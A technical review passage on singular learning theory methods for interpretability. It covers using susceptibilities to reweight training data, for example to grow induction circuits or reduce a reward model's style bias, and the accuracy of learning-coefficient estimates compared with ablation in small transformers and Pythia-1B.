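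### Inverting the response matrix

George Wang and Daniel Murfet turned this test into a method in *Patterning* (ICML 2026). They choose a change they want inside the network and calculate which change in the data should produce it.

Turn the response matrix on its side, with one row per component and one column per token, and call it χ. Let dh be a list of small changes to the tokens' weights in the training data, and dμ the resulting changes in the components' average rise in loss. Up to a constant factor,

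dμ = χ · dh.

A response matrix has far more tokens than components, so many data changes would produce the same dμ. The one with the smallest sum of squares is

dh = χ† · dμ,

where χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which generalizes the ordinary inverse to tables that are not square. The singular value decomposition writes χ as a sum of modes, each linking a pattern over tokens to a pattern over components with strength σ. The pseudo-inverse runs each mode backwards and divides by σ.

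That division makes weak modes expensive. Suppose two heads respond to two kinds of token almost alike:

| | Token kind 1 | Token kind 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Head B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Adding one unit of each kind raises heads A and B by 1.8 each. Adding a unit of kind 1 and removing a unit of kind 2 raises A by only 0.2 and lowers B by 0.2. Raising A by 1 and lowering B by 1 therefore requires adding five units of kind 1 and removing five of kind 2, which also multiplies any error in the small difference between the heads by five. In the small transformer, the first direction, which moves all the heads together, explains 95.75% of the variance, and the induction direction explains 2.24%. Variance is proportional to the square of σ, so moving the induction circuit takes about 6.5 times as much reweighting as moving all the heads together. Some targets lie outside every mode,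 and no reweighting can reach them.

### Growing and suppressing an induction circuit

For their first experiment, Wang and Murfet chose the induction direction as the target, which reduces the calculation to weighting tokens by their scores on that direction. They collected readings for about 4,000 training steps' worth of text. In the training loss, they gave a new weight to tokens scoring below −2, which are mostly induction patterns. They kept the normal weight of 1 for tokens scoring above 0 and gave those in between an intermediate weight. For each new weight, they trained four models from scratch, repeating the same text for about 20,000 steps.

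| Weight on strong induction tokens | Induction heads | Variance in the second direction (one model each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger than normal | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

They identified induction heads by a standard score based on where each head attends, so the main result doesn't depend on susceptibilities. Previous-token heads, the other half of the circuit, followed a similar pattern. Setting the weight to 0 also shifted the readings for word parts, word ends, numbers and opening brackets, and the model's loss on ordinary text was the highest of the four.

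This is good evidence that the induction direction links the right data to the right heads, but weaker evidence that one needs susceptibilities to find that link. A researcher who already knows what an induction pattern is could directly give less weight to repeated token pairs, and the experiment did not test this alternative. Measuring the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

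Two smaller experiments ran the test in the other direction, changing the training data by hand to see whether the susceptibilities would change too. In one, the researchers shortened every run of spaces to a single space. The "spacing fin" on the original model's token map lost its shape, and its tokens spread out elsewhere. In the other, they replaced half of all closing curly brackets with runs of 1 to 50 of them, and a new fin appeared, with its tokens ordered by how many brackets came before them. The second result is more impressive because the change produced an arrangement that the original model did not have.

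### Choosing between two algorithms

The other main experiment in *Patterning*, which had a harder target, trained small transformers to classify sequences of up to 40 parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but nests them wrongly, such as "))((", so a model could reach perfect training accuracy either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the counts are equal. The left-out sequences show which rule a model learned, because a model that checks nesting rejects them and one that only compares counts accepts them.

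Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so in the Bayesian theory the posterior should prefer the one with the lower LLC. The researchers aimed to raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other. They measured susceptibilities for the whole network, without restricting them to components, in models that had learned each rule. This gives a table with two rows, χᴺ for nesting and χᴱ for counting, and one column per training sequence. If the rows are orthogonal and equally long, the pseudo-inverse gives

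dh ∝ χᴱ − χᴺ

for a shift towards nesting, and the reverse for a shift towards counting. The general formula has extra terms, which they left out.

They took 1,024 training sequences and compared the average susceptibilities of three strongly nesting models with those of three strongly counting ones. The sequences whose susceptibilities were highest in the nesting models relative to the counting models were "almost nested", which means they were correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. At the other extreme were some correctly nested sequences with no obvious theme, but they instead used incorrect sequences that were nearly as extreme and easier to describe. These "almost equal" sequences have two parentheses too many of one kind and tend to close more than they have opened. The resulting datasets are therefore simplified versions of what the formula prescribes.

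| Training data | Prediction | Mean accuracy on left-out sequences (100 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| Extra almost-nested sequences | More counting | 0.004 |
| Extra almost-equal sequences | More nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went the way the researchers predicted, and in the first, all 100 models learned to count. Few people would have guessed from the sequences alone which rule each set would favour, so this test supports the measurement more strongly than the induction experiment does. A third dataset that repeated an arbitrary set of sequences equally often would make the test stronger.

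The results only partly supported the mechanism. Adding almost-nested sequences raised the LLC of nesting models and left that of counting models nearly unchanged, as planned. Adding almost-equal sequences should have raised the LLC of counting models, but the LLC fell for all the models, especially the nesting ones. The gap between the two groups moved in the predicted direction, but for a reason the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that the data change was too large for a first-order calculation. The prediction could also fail for a tiny change, because an estimated LLC can rise where the susceptibility is negative, as the one-weight example showed.

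### Correcting the bias of a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) moved from toy tasks to a reward model with nine billion weights. A reward model scores answers to a prompt, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. It learns from pairs of answers, one of them preferred, and its loss on a pair is −log of the probability it gives to that preference. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, partly because the preferred answer in the training data is more often the longer one.

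A benchmark called RM-Bench measures this bias. On its Easy pairs the correct answer is the longer or more formatted one, on Normal pairs the two match in style, and on Hard pairs the wrong answer looks richer. The researchers trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs and measured how its loss on each split would respond to each pair. They then set each pair's weight to

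1 + α · (χ† dμ),

with the target dμ = (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard and a strength α of 250. The target asks for a higher loss on Easy pairs, where relying on style helps, and a lower one on Hard pairs. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

Across five training runs, accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The model relied less on style, as the researchers intended, but it did not get better at judging content, since its accuracy on Normal pairs fell by 1.5 points. SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses formatting features from a sparse autoencoder while the model runs, has improved accuracy on Hard pairs by up to 13.2 points with a different reward model. Reweighting by length alone overcorrected,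 making the model more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, and hurt performance much more on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2. So the susceptibilities reflected more than a preference for short answers.

The worst side effect was a 44-point fall in accuracy on Easy pairs with harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. When the researchers reset these pairs' weights to 1 and trained again, the fall shrank to 13 points and the gain on Hard pairs remained. This is the best-controlled attribution in the study because the researchers identified particular data, changed only their weights and checked the result by retraining.

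A second target treated five categories separately, asking in each for a higher Easy loss and an equally lower Hard loss:

| Category | Change asked for | Hard accuracy | Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.5 | +12.1 | −2.0 |
| Code | 2.0 | +2.1 | −2.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | +22.7 | −17.2 |
| Harmful requests | 1.0 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 1.0 | +9.8 | −1.7 |

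This removed the worst side effect, although the drop in RewardBench 2 score grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points. The sizes of the accuracy changes didn't match the targets. Code had the largest target but changed by no more than its standard error, while mathematics had one of the smallest and changed most. The changes shouldn't be expected to be exactly proportional to the targets, because accuracy is not the same as loss and the model was already 97% accurate on Hard pairs for harmful requests. But code accuracy on Hard pairs started at 29%, which left plenty of room to improve.

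The first-order theory could not have predicted the sizes of the effects. At these settings it predicts that the Hard loss will fall by about 2, but a model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues accept that they are far outside the range where the approximation holds and claim only that it gives a useful direction. They also chose the target and the strength after trying several and checking both benchmarks, so neither benchmark is a clean test.

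The researchers then reused the weights, unchanged, to train other models:

| Model | Gain on Hard pairs, first target | Gain on Hard pairs, second target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | +8.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | +6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | +1.9 |

Within the Gemma family, one measurement, which took about 2,000 hours on a current graphics processor, worked for three models. It worked much less well for Meta's Llama, where SteerRM gained 9.2 points. This complicates attribution, because the same 74,508 pairs evidently do not have the same effect in every network trained on them.

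The experiment also tests less than its size suggests, because its susceptibilities describe how the whole network's losses on a benchmark respond to data and don't measure individual components. They support the link from data to behaviour, but leave open whether susceptibilities correctly identify which heads of a nine-billion-weight model a set of examples has shaped.

### Data whose rules are known

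With language, nobody can list exactly which predictions depend on a given pattern. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* by using simulated systems. The work is not fully independent of the method's developers, because Hitchcock has since joined Resolution, where Wang and Murfet now work.

The researchers first studied 16 × 16 grids in which each site is either occupied or empty. They used only grids that percolate, meaning that a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million weights learned to predict the sites one at a time, starting from the bottom row, on grids whose occupation probability h ranged from 0.35 to 0.6. Because h is already a parameter of the data distribution, the researchers could study, without a separate probe distribution, how the expected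 loss responds when h rises.

Under the rules, a site is *critical* if, given the sites the model has seen so far, leaving it empty would make a connection impossible. Most sites are not critical, and their losses dominate the total. The researchers therefore calculated the susceptibility twice, once with the loss from all sites and once with the loss from critical sites alone. The all-site susceptibility was negative for h below about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it, which they took to show only that the model fitted the middle of the range best. The critical-site susceptibility was positive everywhere and largest at low h, so they predicted that training on sparse grids would speed up learning to make connections.

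The researchers tested this by training new models on data biased towards low or high h. Each model saw the bottom eight rows of a grid and filled in the top eight, and they measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Models trained on sparser grids learned to make connections sooner, as predicted. This makes sense because a sparse random grid rarely connects, so requiring a connection narrows down where its sites can be more than it would in a dense grid.

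The susceptibility gave cleaner results than three simpler measurements. The ordinary loss did not rise or fall steadily with h, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to rank the settings. The overlap between the gradient at each h and the gradient at critical sites came close to the susceptibility and took less computation. It ranked the settings consistently, though it changed sign twice while the model was learning to connect. Both susceptibilities shrank towards zero as training went on, so their final size does not measure how much the model has learned about percolation.

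The second system was a box of 64 colliding particles, and the model had to predict their state a moment later. Hitchcock and colleagues defined a setting for this data that gives more weight to states with larger collision forces. The susceptibility of the attention heads to this setting was positive early in training and turned negative just as the model's error on colliding particles dropped. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat, so measuring only that would have shown no sign of the new ability. The researchers did not retrain these models, so the only evidence is that the sign change and the drop in error happened at the same time.

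### The gap between a posterior and a training run

These successes are a little surprising, because the theory does not describe retraining. A susceptibility concerns the localized posterior, an equilibrium around weights that training has already found. Retraining starts from other weights, which were random for the small transformers and Gemma's or Llama's existing weights for the reward models. Susceptibilities measured in a model that has an induction circuit can describe how more repetition would tighten that circuit, but predicting whether a new network would form one requires a further hypothesis. *Patterning* states it openly as the hypothesis that gradient descent tends to find the solutions the posterior favours.

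The parentheses experiment suggests that this holds only loosely. With 200,000 training sequences, a difference of 1/2 between the LLCs of two equally accurate solutions should give posterior odds of about 450 to 1 in favor of the one with the lower LLC, ignoring constant factors. The models trained on the original data were nevertheless divided between the two rules. Gradient descent may also favor solutions with lower LLCs, but it does so much less strongly than the posterior or has strong initial biases of its own.

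Even in simple cases, susceptibilities can also fail to predict the effect of changing the training data. In the earlier prose-and-code example, the susceptibility to code is exactly zero, but raising the share of code from 10% to 20% moves the best value of x from 0 to 0.11.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, by Truong Xuan Khanh, measured how a disturbance affects continued training. Khanh trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97, took 114 checkpoints from 20 runs and continued each one three times with and without the disturbance. The disturbance tripled the optimiser's weight decay for 200 steps but did not change the training data, so the experiment does not test susceptibilities.

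After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variation in response, and chance differences between repeated continuations accounted for the other 7%. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000. A checkpoint thus has a characteristic response, but it becomes harder to detect as training goes on. Predicting the result of retraining a model from a random start means looking tens of thousands of steps ahead, which is one reason to average over many runs, as in the parentheses experiment.

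Khanh also asked whether internal measurements could pair up checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike. Fifteen statistics of the weights, activations and gradients helped to predict responses within a run. Across runs, adding them to the loss and the size of the weights improved the matches by 16%, but 30% of control trials with shuffled statistics did at least as well. A measurement can therefore help predict how one network will respond without showing that two networks are in the same state. Equal responses are also only limited evidence of a shared state, since two checkpoints that react alike to more weight decay may react differently to more code. The result comes from one toy task, but it is a reason not to assume that a measurement from one training run holds for another.

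### Changes that no reading would register

When a change to the training data has the predicted effect on a structure, that is strong evidence that the model has the structure, because the researcher has made it appear, disappear or be replaced by another by acting on its supposed cause. In each of these experiments, though, the researchers knew what they were looking for. They had a score for induction heads, a set of sequences that distinguishes nesting from counting, and a benchmark for style.

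With three benchmark losses and 74,508 preference pairs, the space of possible reweightings has 74,508 dimensions, and at least 74,505 of them leave all three predicted losses unchanged. A model trained on one of those reweightings could differ from the original in many ways that the three losses would not predict. Wang and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with their first reward model. They targeted a higher loss on Easy pairs as a whole, and three averages could not show that so much of the increase would fall on harmless but alarming requests. They discovered the damage because RM-Bench happened to score that category separately.

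## How accurate are the estimates, and do they agree with interventions on the network?

Retraining can show that a susceptibility points in a useful direction, but this doesn't show that the estimates behind it are accurate. Accuracy matters when someone compares two heads or takes a small value to mean that a head learned little. Researchers have compared some estimates with coefficients known from theory, and others with ablation results.

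### What the published settings count

Baker and colleagues ran SGLD on the small transformer at nβ = 30 and γ = 300, with a step size of 0.001. At these settings, a direction of curvature μ contributes

½ × μ / (μ + 10)

to the estimated learning coefficient if the loss is quadratic, instead of the exact 1/2, so weakly constrained directions nearly vanish.

This happens because the inverse temperature is low. The loss is an average per token, so nβ = 30 gives the data the weight of thirty tokens. A Bayesian learner who started with a strong prior centered on the trained weights and then saw thirty tokens would end up with the same distribution over weights. Thirty tokens can rule out a change to the weights only if the change raises the loss a lot.

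The formula also assumes a perfect sampler. SGLD moves in finite steps, and in steep directions it overshoots, which spreads the samples too widely. Ji and colleagues worked out what the standard SGLD update returns for a quadratic loss. For a long run with step size ε, their result multiplies each contribution by 1 / (1 − ε(nβμ + γ)/4). With the published settings this gives:

| Curvature | Exact coefficient | Perfect sampler | SGLD, step size 0.001 |
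|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.455 | 2.6 |

The run diverges when the curvature exceeds about 123. The published runs gave finite values, so the small transformer's heads presumably have few directions with curvature that high.

Together, the two errors can hide large differences between heads. A head with 1,000 directions of curvature 1 has an exact coefficient of 500 but an estimate of about 50. A head with 20 directions of curvature 100 has an exact coefficient of 10 but an estimate of about 52. Real heads have a mixture of curvatures, and nobody has published the full mixture for the small transformer's heads, so it is hard to say how far off their estimates are.

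Raising nβ would help with the shallow directions. At nβ = 3,000, a direction would need a curvature of only 0.1 to count for half its true value. But a direction of curvature 100 would then need steps about ninety times smaller, and much longer runs. Ji and colleagues tried high inverse temperatures on seven components of Pythia-1B, using a more careful sampler that computes exact slopes and corrects for the step size by rejecting some moves. The sampler passed their convergence check in 405 of 630 cases. The failures were concentrated at the highest inverse temperatures, where the estimate should be closest to the exact coefficient, and in MLPs whose samples ranged too widely.

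### Networks with known coefficients

In Lau and colleagues' successful tests on deep linear networks, each chain covered the whole network and ran for at least 10,000 steps. The estimates for individual heads come from chains of 100 or 200 steps. The tests show that SGLD can recover a coefficient under much better conditions, but not that it does so at the settings researchers use for heads.

Hitchcock and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark of local samplers, by Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland, as evidence that this kind of sampling recovers information about the geometry around the trained weights. That is a weaker claim than saying it recovers the right value, and the evidence comes from researchers who use the method themselves.

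Few networks have a known coefficient, so a new formula is useful as an answer key. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived one for networks with a single hidden layer whose units square their input. Their subject is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. For d inputs, p outputs and K hidden units, the coefficient of a typical solution is

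½ × K × (d + p − 1),

up to a limit that very wide networks reach. For addition modulo 97, d is 194 and p is 97, so 100 hidden units give a coefficient of 14,500. The network has 29,100 weights, and half of that is 14,550. The difference of 50 comes from one free direction per unit, because doubling a unit's input weights and quartering its output weights changes nothing.

Such a formula can give too high a value for a trained network, because the network may have reached a special solution that has fewer distinct units than the architecture allows and therefore a lower coefficient. Cullen and colleagues tested their prediction for fully trained networks by checking how the estimates vary with p and K. They also report that estimated LLCs follow the onset of generalization during training. Both results compare estimates with each other, so they would hold even if an error affected all the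 estimates equally.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, by Einar Urdshals, Edmund Lau and colleagues, reports LLC estimates for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Baker and colleagues cite it as establishing estimation at scale, and it shows that researchers can run the sampler on models of that size. But nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model, so the accuracy of these estimates has to be judged by whether they agree with other evidence.

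### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues chose ablation for this comparison. They needed a skill whose mechanism they could identify without singular learning theory, so they chose bracket matching. The model reads a string of nested brackets of four types and has to predict each closing bracket, which must match the most recent bracket still open. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a list of open brackets, called a stack, so researchers know what the model should track at every position.

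They identified the circuit in the final model as follows:

1. Replace the output of each of the 144 components with zero, one at a time, and measure the damage.
2. Starting from an ablated model, restore components until it recovers 80% of the original margin between the correct closing bracket and a wrong one.
3. Work out what each remaining component does from its attention patterns, from path patching and from probes, which are simple linear readouts trained to recover a quantity from the model's internal activity.
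4. Check the result on strings that played no part in the earlier steps.

Twenty-six components remained, in five stages. The early ones encode the tokens and update the stack, and the later ones identify which type of bracket is due, choose the matching token and shape the final prediction. Removing the stack information from the components that write it reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random information of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

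The circuit is well supported, but the test involves a skill the model has only partly learned. The model predicts the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of positions, and most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints from its training. At each one, the researchers ablated every component and measured the geometry of the loss around that component's weights. They used six checkpoints to choose their settings and the other 148 for the statistics.

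### How far the samples stray

Ji and colleagues first ran the standard estimator on every component at every checkpoint. The samples moved each weight by several times the typical size of the weights in its matrix, which changed the model's predictions. The resulting estimates describe a wide region around the network, most of which behaves differently from the network. They report that this also happens under standard settings.

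Their own sampler settings look very different from those of Timaeus:

| | Small transformer | Pythia-1B, one head |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature nβ | 30 | 1.77 |
| Localization strength γ | 300 | 0.012 |
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.000025 |
| Steps per chain | 100 or 200 | 160 |
| Typical movement of a free weight | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The warning still applies to Timaeus's results, even though the pull towards the trained weights is 25,000 times weaker in the Pythia-1B runs. The last row, calculated from the other four for a weight that has no effect on the loss, is the same in both columns. At γ = 300, the weight settles about 0.06 from its starting point within a few steps. At γ = 0.012, it could eventually move about 9 away, but 160 such small steps take it only 0.06.

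Whether 0.06 is a large movement depends on the size of the weights. Common initialization methods give wider networks smaller weights, so the same movement probably disturbs the small transformer less than Pythia-1B. The warning is therefore most relevant to measurements on models of around a billion weights with γ near 300. It also applies to some extent to the small transformer, where a head with a reading above 0.6 at nβ = 30 has samples that raise the loss by more than 0.02 per token on average. Ji and colleagues accept a change in predictions of at most about 0.02 as local.

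In 90.5% of the Pythia-1B measurements, the loss was still rising during the last 60 steps, so the samples had not settled. Among readings above 0.1, averaging over those 60 steps instead of all 160 typically made the reading 1.89 times as large. The ranking of the components hardly changed (correlation 0.994). The small transformer doesn't have this problem because the strong pull settles most directions quickly.

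Strengthening the pull toward the trained weights is not a simple fix. If the typical weight is 0.02 and we want samples to move a free weight by a tenth of that, γ must be 250,000. At nβ = 30, a direction of curvature 100 then contributes 0.006 to the estimate instead of 0.5. The samples are practically random noise around the trained weights, and the estimate is proportional to the total curvature (the Hessian trace).

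Ji and colleagues did not use SGLD for their main measurements. They drew random disturbances of a chosen size, discarded any that changed the predictions too much, and reweighted the rest to imitate the posterior. With disturbances of 10% of the typical weight size, the loss was within about 0.7% of its quadratic approximation, so the estimate in this region reflects almost only curvature. This weakens the case for the method, since the appeal of singular learning theory is that it handles losses that are not quadratic. Directions in which the loss is not quadratic could still matter for the exact coefficient, but they would show up only at much finer tolerances than the researchers could sample.

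The researchers did not need to sample for the quadratic part. They estimated the distribution of curvatures for each component and used it in the formula to compute the estimate at any inverse temperature. The estimate kept growing as nβ increased, by about four times for each tenfold increase at the high end and faster beyond that. If a component's directions were clearly divided into constrained and free ones, the estimate would have leveled off at half the number of constrained directions. So in Pythia-1B, the number of constrained directions in a component depends on where the researcher sets the threshold.

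Readings from the wide-ranging SGLD samples still rose and fell over training with how well a probe could recover the distance to the most recent open bracket. The median correlation across components was 0.71, or 0.59 after removing the common trend over time. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was only 0.05, so the readings followed the skill's gradual growth but did not track when it grew.

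### Which measurements follow ablation

Ji and colleagues ranked the 144 components at the final checkpoint by estimated learning coefficient and by how much zeroing each one changed the predictions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64. If both quantities were roughly normally distributed, about 73% of pairs of components would be in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance. The estimates came from a sampler that corrects for its step size, so the result is stronger evidence for the coefficient itself than for the usual SGLD estimate of it.

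On brackets in natural text the correlation fell to 0.16, meaning the two methods put about 55% of pairs in the same order. The researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text, so they could not check whether the estimates or the ablations were the better guide. This weak agreement matters because people want to use these measurements on natural text. Wang and colleagues had found a closer match on natural text in the small transformer, but that comparison covered only 16 heads.

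During training, a component's geometry tended to change when its importance did. The researchers measured changes in total curvature and ablation effect between neighbouring checkpoints, then removed what they could explain by the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The correlation between the remaining changes was positive for 97% of components, with a median of 0.51. The correlation between the values themselves, after the same adjustments, was only 0.15.

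Much of the 0.51 correlation is not specific to the component, because replacing each component's own ablation history with the median history of all 144 still gave a correlation of 0.50. The table compares total curvature with two alternatives, the count of constrained directions and scaling curvature. The count of constrained directions is the estimate at a very high inverse temperature. Scaling curvature measures how fast the predictions change when the component's output becomes slightly larger or smaller. The correlations for these two also adjust for total curvature.

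| Measurement | All components | Circuit | Others | Against the median history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Scaling curvature | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

Of the rows, the count comes closest to what a learning coefficient is supposed to measure. It is more specific to each component than total curvature, but it almost fails for the 26 components that carry out the task. Ji and colleagues explain that these components become more important by growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain, which changes the total curvature but not the count.

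In a one-weight example, a model outputs s × θ plus fixed noise, and training has set θ to 1. The exact coefficient is 1/2 for any nonzero s, because the data constrain θ. Setting θ to zero changes the predictions by s²/2 in KL divergence, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the estimate is 0.0005 for s = 0.1 and 0.455 for s = 10. The estimate tracks the effect of ablation better than the exact coefficient does because it is biased towards steep directions. Agreement with ablation is therefore some evidence that the estimates identify important components, but not that they are accurate estimates of the learning coefficient.

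Scaling curvature agrees best with ablation, which is not very surprising because a small change to a component's output is a mild form of ablation. Once the researchers adjusted for scaling curvature, total curvature had almost no remaining association with ablation (0.07 for changes). Scaling curvature also needs no sampling over weights, so it seems the better choice for predicting ablation effects with little compute. The case for learning coefficients has to rest on something else, such as their link to generalization.

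For 43 pairs of components in the circuit, a curvature measure of their interaction had a correlation of 0.14 to 0.16 with the part of their joint ablation effect that a simpler, linearized model did not reproduce. For matched control pairs, the correlation was 0.05.

A final experiment used hybrid models to find where changes in a component's curvature come from. Each hybrid combined weights from two checkpoints, for example one head from the later checkpoint and the rest of the network from the earlier one. On average, the weights in the layers after the component accounted for 44% of the change, the weights before it for 35%, and its own weights for 21%. Total curvature rose late in training, and changes in the component's input typically accounted for all of this rise. Changes in the component's own weights would have lowered it slightly.

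In Wang and colleagues' work, a bend in a head's curve may reflect changes elsewhere in the network that made the same head more or less important. The curves can still show when a head's role changes, but they don't show that the head itself learned something at that moment.

All of these results come from one model and one artificial task. An independent set of strings reproduced the curvature histories almost exactly, so the measurements are stable, but unlike the exact coefficient, they depend on the units of the weights. When the researchers measured the weights of seven components relative to their size at each checkpoint instead of their final size, the histories of total curvature had a median correlation of only 0.60 with the originals.

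### Single tokens and single heads

Baker and colleagues made a similar comparison for susceptibilities in the small transformer. For heads 0:0 and 1:2, on tokens from GitHub code and generated mathematics problems, they plotted the head's per-token susceptibility against the change in the token's loss after zeroing the head's output. If both measure how much the head helps with the token, the correlation should be clearly negative, because a helpful head has a negative susceptibility and zeroing its output raises the loss. The correlation was negligible for both heads on both datasets.

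They conclude that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not. In one legal text, for example, the positive susceptibilities of head 1:4 clearly picked out repeated sequences, while the ablation results and token losses showed no such pattern. Alternatively, the susceptibilities for single tokens could be mostly noise. We would expect a negligible correlation with ablation in either case.

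The per-token readings are unlikely to be pure noise. Their average agreed well with separately measured dataset susceptibilities, and the induction circuit appeared in all four models. The readings also increase with context length, especially in the multigram heads of the second layer, which random errors would not do. But these results all average over many tokens. A reading for one head on one token could still be very noisy, since it comes from four chains of 100 correlated draws each. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their main limitation and say that the effect of the SGLD settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

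A third possibility is that the correlations are low because one pattern, nearly uniform across heads, dominates the readings. That pattern accounts for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second, whereas ablating one head measures something specific to that head. If the uniform pattern is unrelated to ablation effects, even a perfect match in the remaining variance would give a correlation of at most about 0.22 in the first layer (the square root of 0.0466) and 0.09 in the second. The negligible correlations may therefore be weak evidence about whether the head-specific part of the readings agrees with ablation.

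Susceptibilities and ablations also respond to different features of a token's loss. Take a head with one weight v, trained to 0, and two tokens whose losses change by 10v² + 3v and 10v² − 3v. The two tokens have equal susceptibilities, because slopes like these (3 and −3 at v = 0) don't affect a susceptibility. Suppose ablation moves v to −0.5. The loss then rises by 1.0 on the first token and by 4.0 on the second. Slopes on single tokens can be large even though they cancel over the training data, so ablation could rank tokens quite differently from a perfectly measured susceptibility.

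Ablation is not a perfect standard either. Baker and colleagues point to earlier studies of self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a removed component, so ablation makes the component look less useful than it was. Zeroing an output also puts the network in a state that did not occur in training.

A better comparison would subtract each token's average over all heads, as Gordon and colleagues do before clustering, and would average over groups of similar tokens to cancel the slopes. Repeating the susceptibility measurements with fresh samples would show how much of a single reading is noise. If two sets of readings for the same head and tokens agreed closely but differed from ablation, that would be good evidence that susceptibilities contain information ablation misses. Without such a check, the results support conclusions about groups of tokens and patterns across heads, but give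 little reason to trust one head's reading on one token.

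## Can a component have learned something and still give a reading of zero?

A component can have learned a lot and still have a refined learning coefficient or a susceptibility of zero. A displaced minimum or a badly chosen step size can cause this, but it can also happen in an exact calculation that involves no sampling. Some zeros are still strong evidence about what a component learned, and the strongest is an exact weight-refined local learning coefficient of zero.

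### What an exact zero proves

Suppose someone could calculate the exact weight-refined LLC of a head on some dataset, and the answer was zero. Let K be the excess loss on those data as a function of the head's weights, with the rest of the network fixed. The trained weights are a local minimum, so K is never negative near them. Suppose also that K is analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Then:

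1. If K is not zero throughout a small region around the trained weights, its power series there has a lowest non-zero term, of some order k.
2. Along most lines through the trained weights, K therefore rises like the k-th power of the distance.
3. The volume of settings with K below t then shrinks at least as fast as t^(1/k), so the coefficient is at least 1/k, which is more than zero.
4. A coefficient of zero therefore means that K is zero throughout a small region. An analytic function that is zero on a small region is zero everywhere, so the head's weights have no effect on the loss at any setting.

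Chen and Murfet state the general theorem that the coefficient is always a positive fraction. The one exception is a loss that does not change at all, and Ji and colleagues assign it a coefficient of zero.

The argument covers setting the head's output weights to zero, so zeroing the head's output cannot change the model's average loss on those data. If K is the KL divergence from the trained model's predictions, each prediction on those inputs also stays the same, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if they all are. With the ordinary loss, only the average has to stay the same, and a rise on one token could exactly offset a fall on another. If the data are the training data, every susceptibility of the head is also zero, because the training loss is the same on every draw.

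If the loss is analytic and stays constant in a small region of a component's weights, it is constant for all settings of those weights. This may not hold if the loss isn't analytic. The softmax function and the smooth nonlinearities in most language models are analytic, but ReLU is not. Suppose a model has one weight x and outputs ReLU(x − 1). The output is 0 for every x below 1, so the coefficient at x = 0 is zero, although moving x to 3 changes the output to 2.

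No estimate can show that the exact coefficient is zero, because any effect on the average loss, however small, makes it positive. A reading of 0.003 at nβ = 30 means that the loss rose by 0.0001 on average. If K, the rise in loss, is never negative, then at most one draw in ten raised the loss by more than 0.001. This describes only small changes to one component, on one dataset, with everything else held fixed, so a component with a small reading can still be important.

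### Two weights that back each other up

Ji and colleagues give an example of a model with two weights, a and b, whose output is f = a + b − ab. Both weights are 1 after training.

| a | b | Output f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When b is 1, the output is 1 whatever a is, so the exact coefficient of a is zero, and the same holds for b. By the covariance formula, both weights also have zero susceptibility to every token. Ablating either weight alone changes nothing, so the usual check would appear to confirm that neither has learned anything, but ablating both takes the output from 1 to 0.

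The natural remedy is to let both weights vary together. If u and v are their distances from 1, the output is 1 − uv and the squared error is u²v². This is the cross-shaped loss from the first section, so the pair has a coefficient of exactly 1/2, although each weight on its own has a coefficient of zero.

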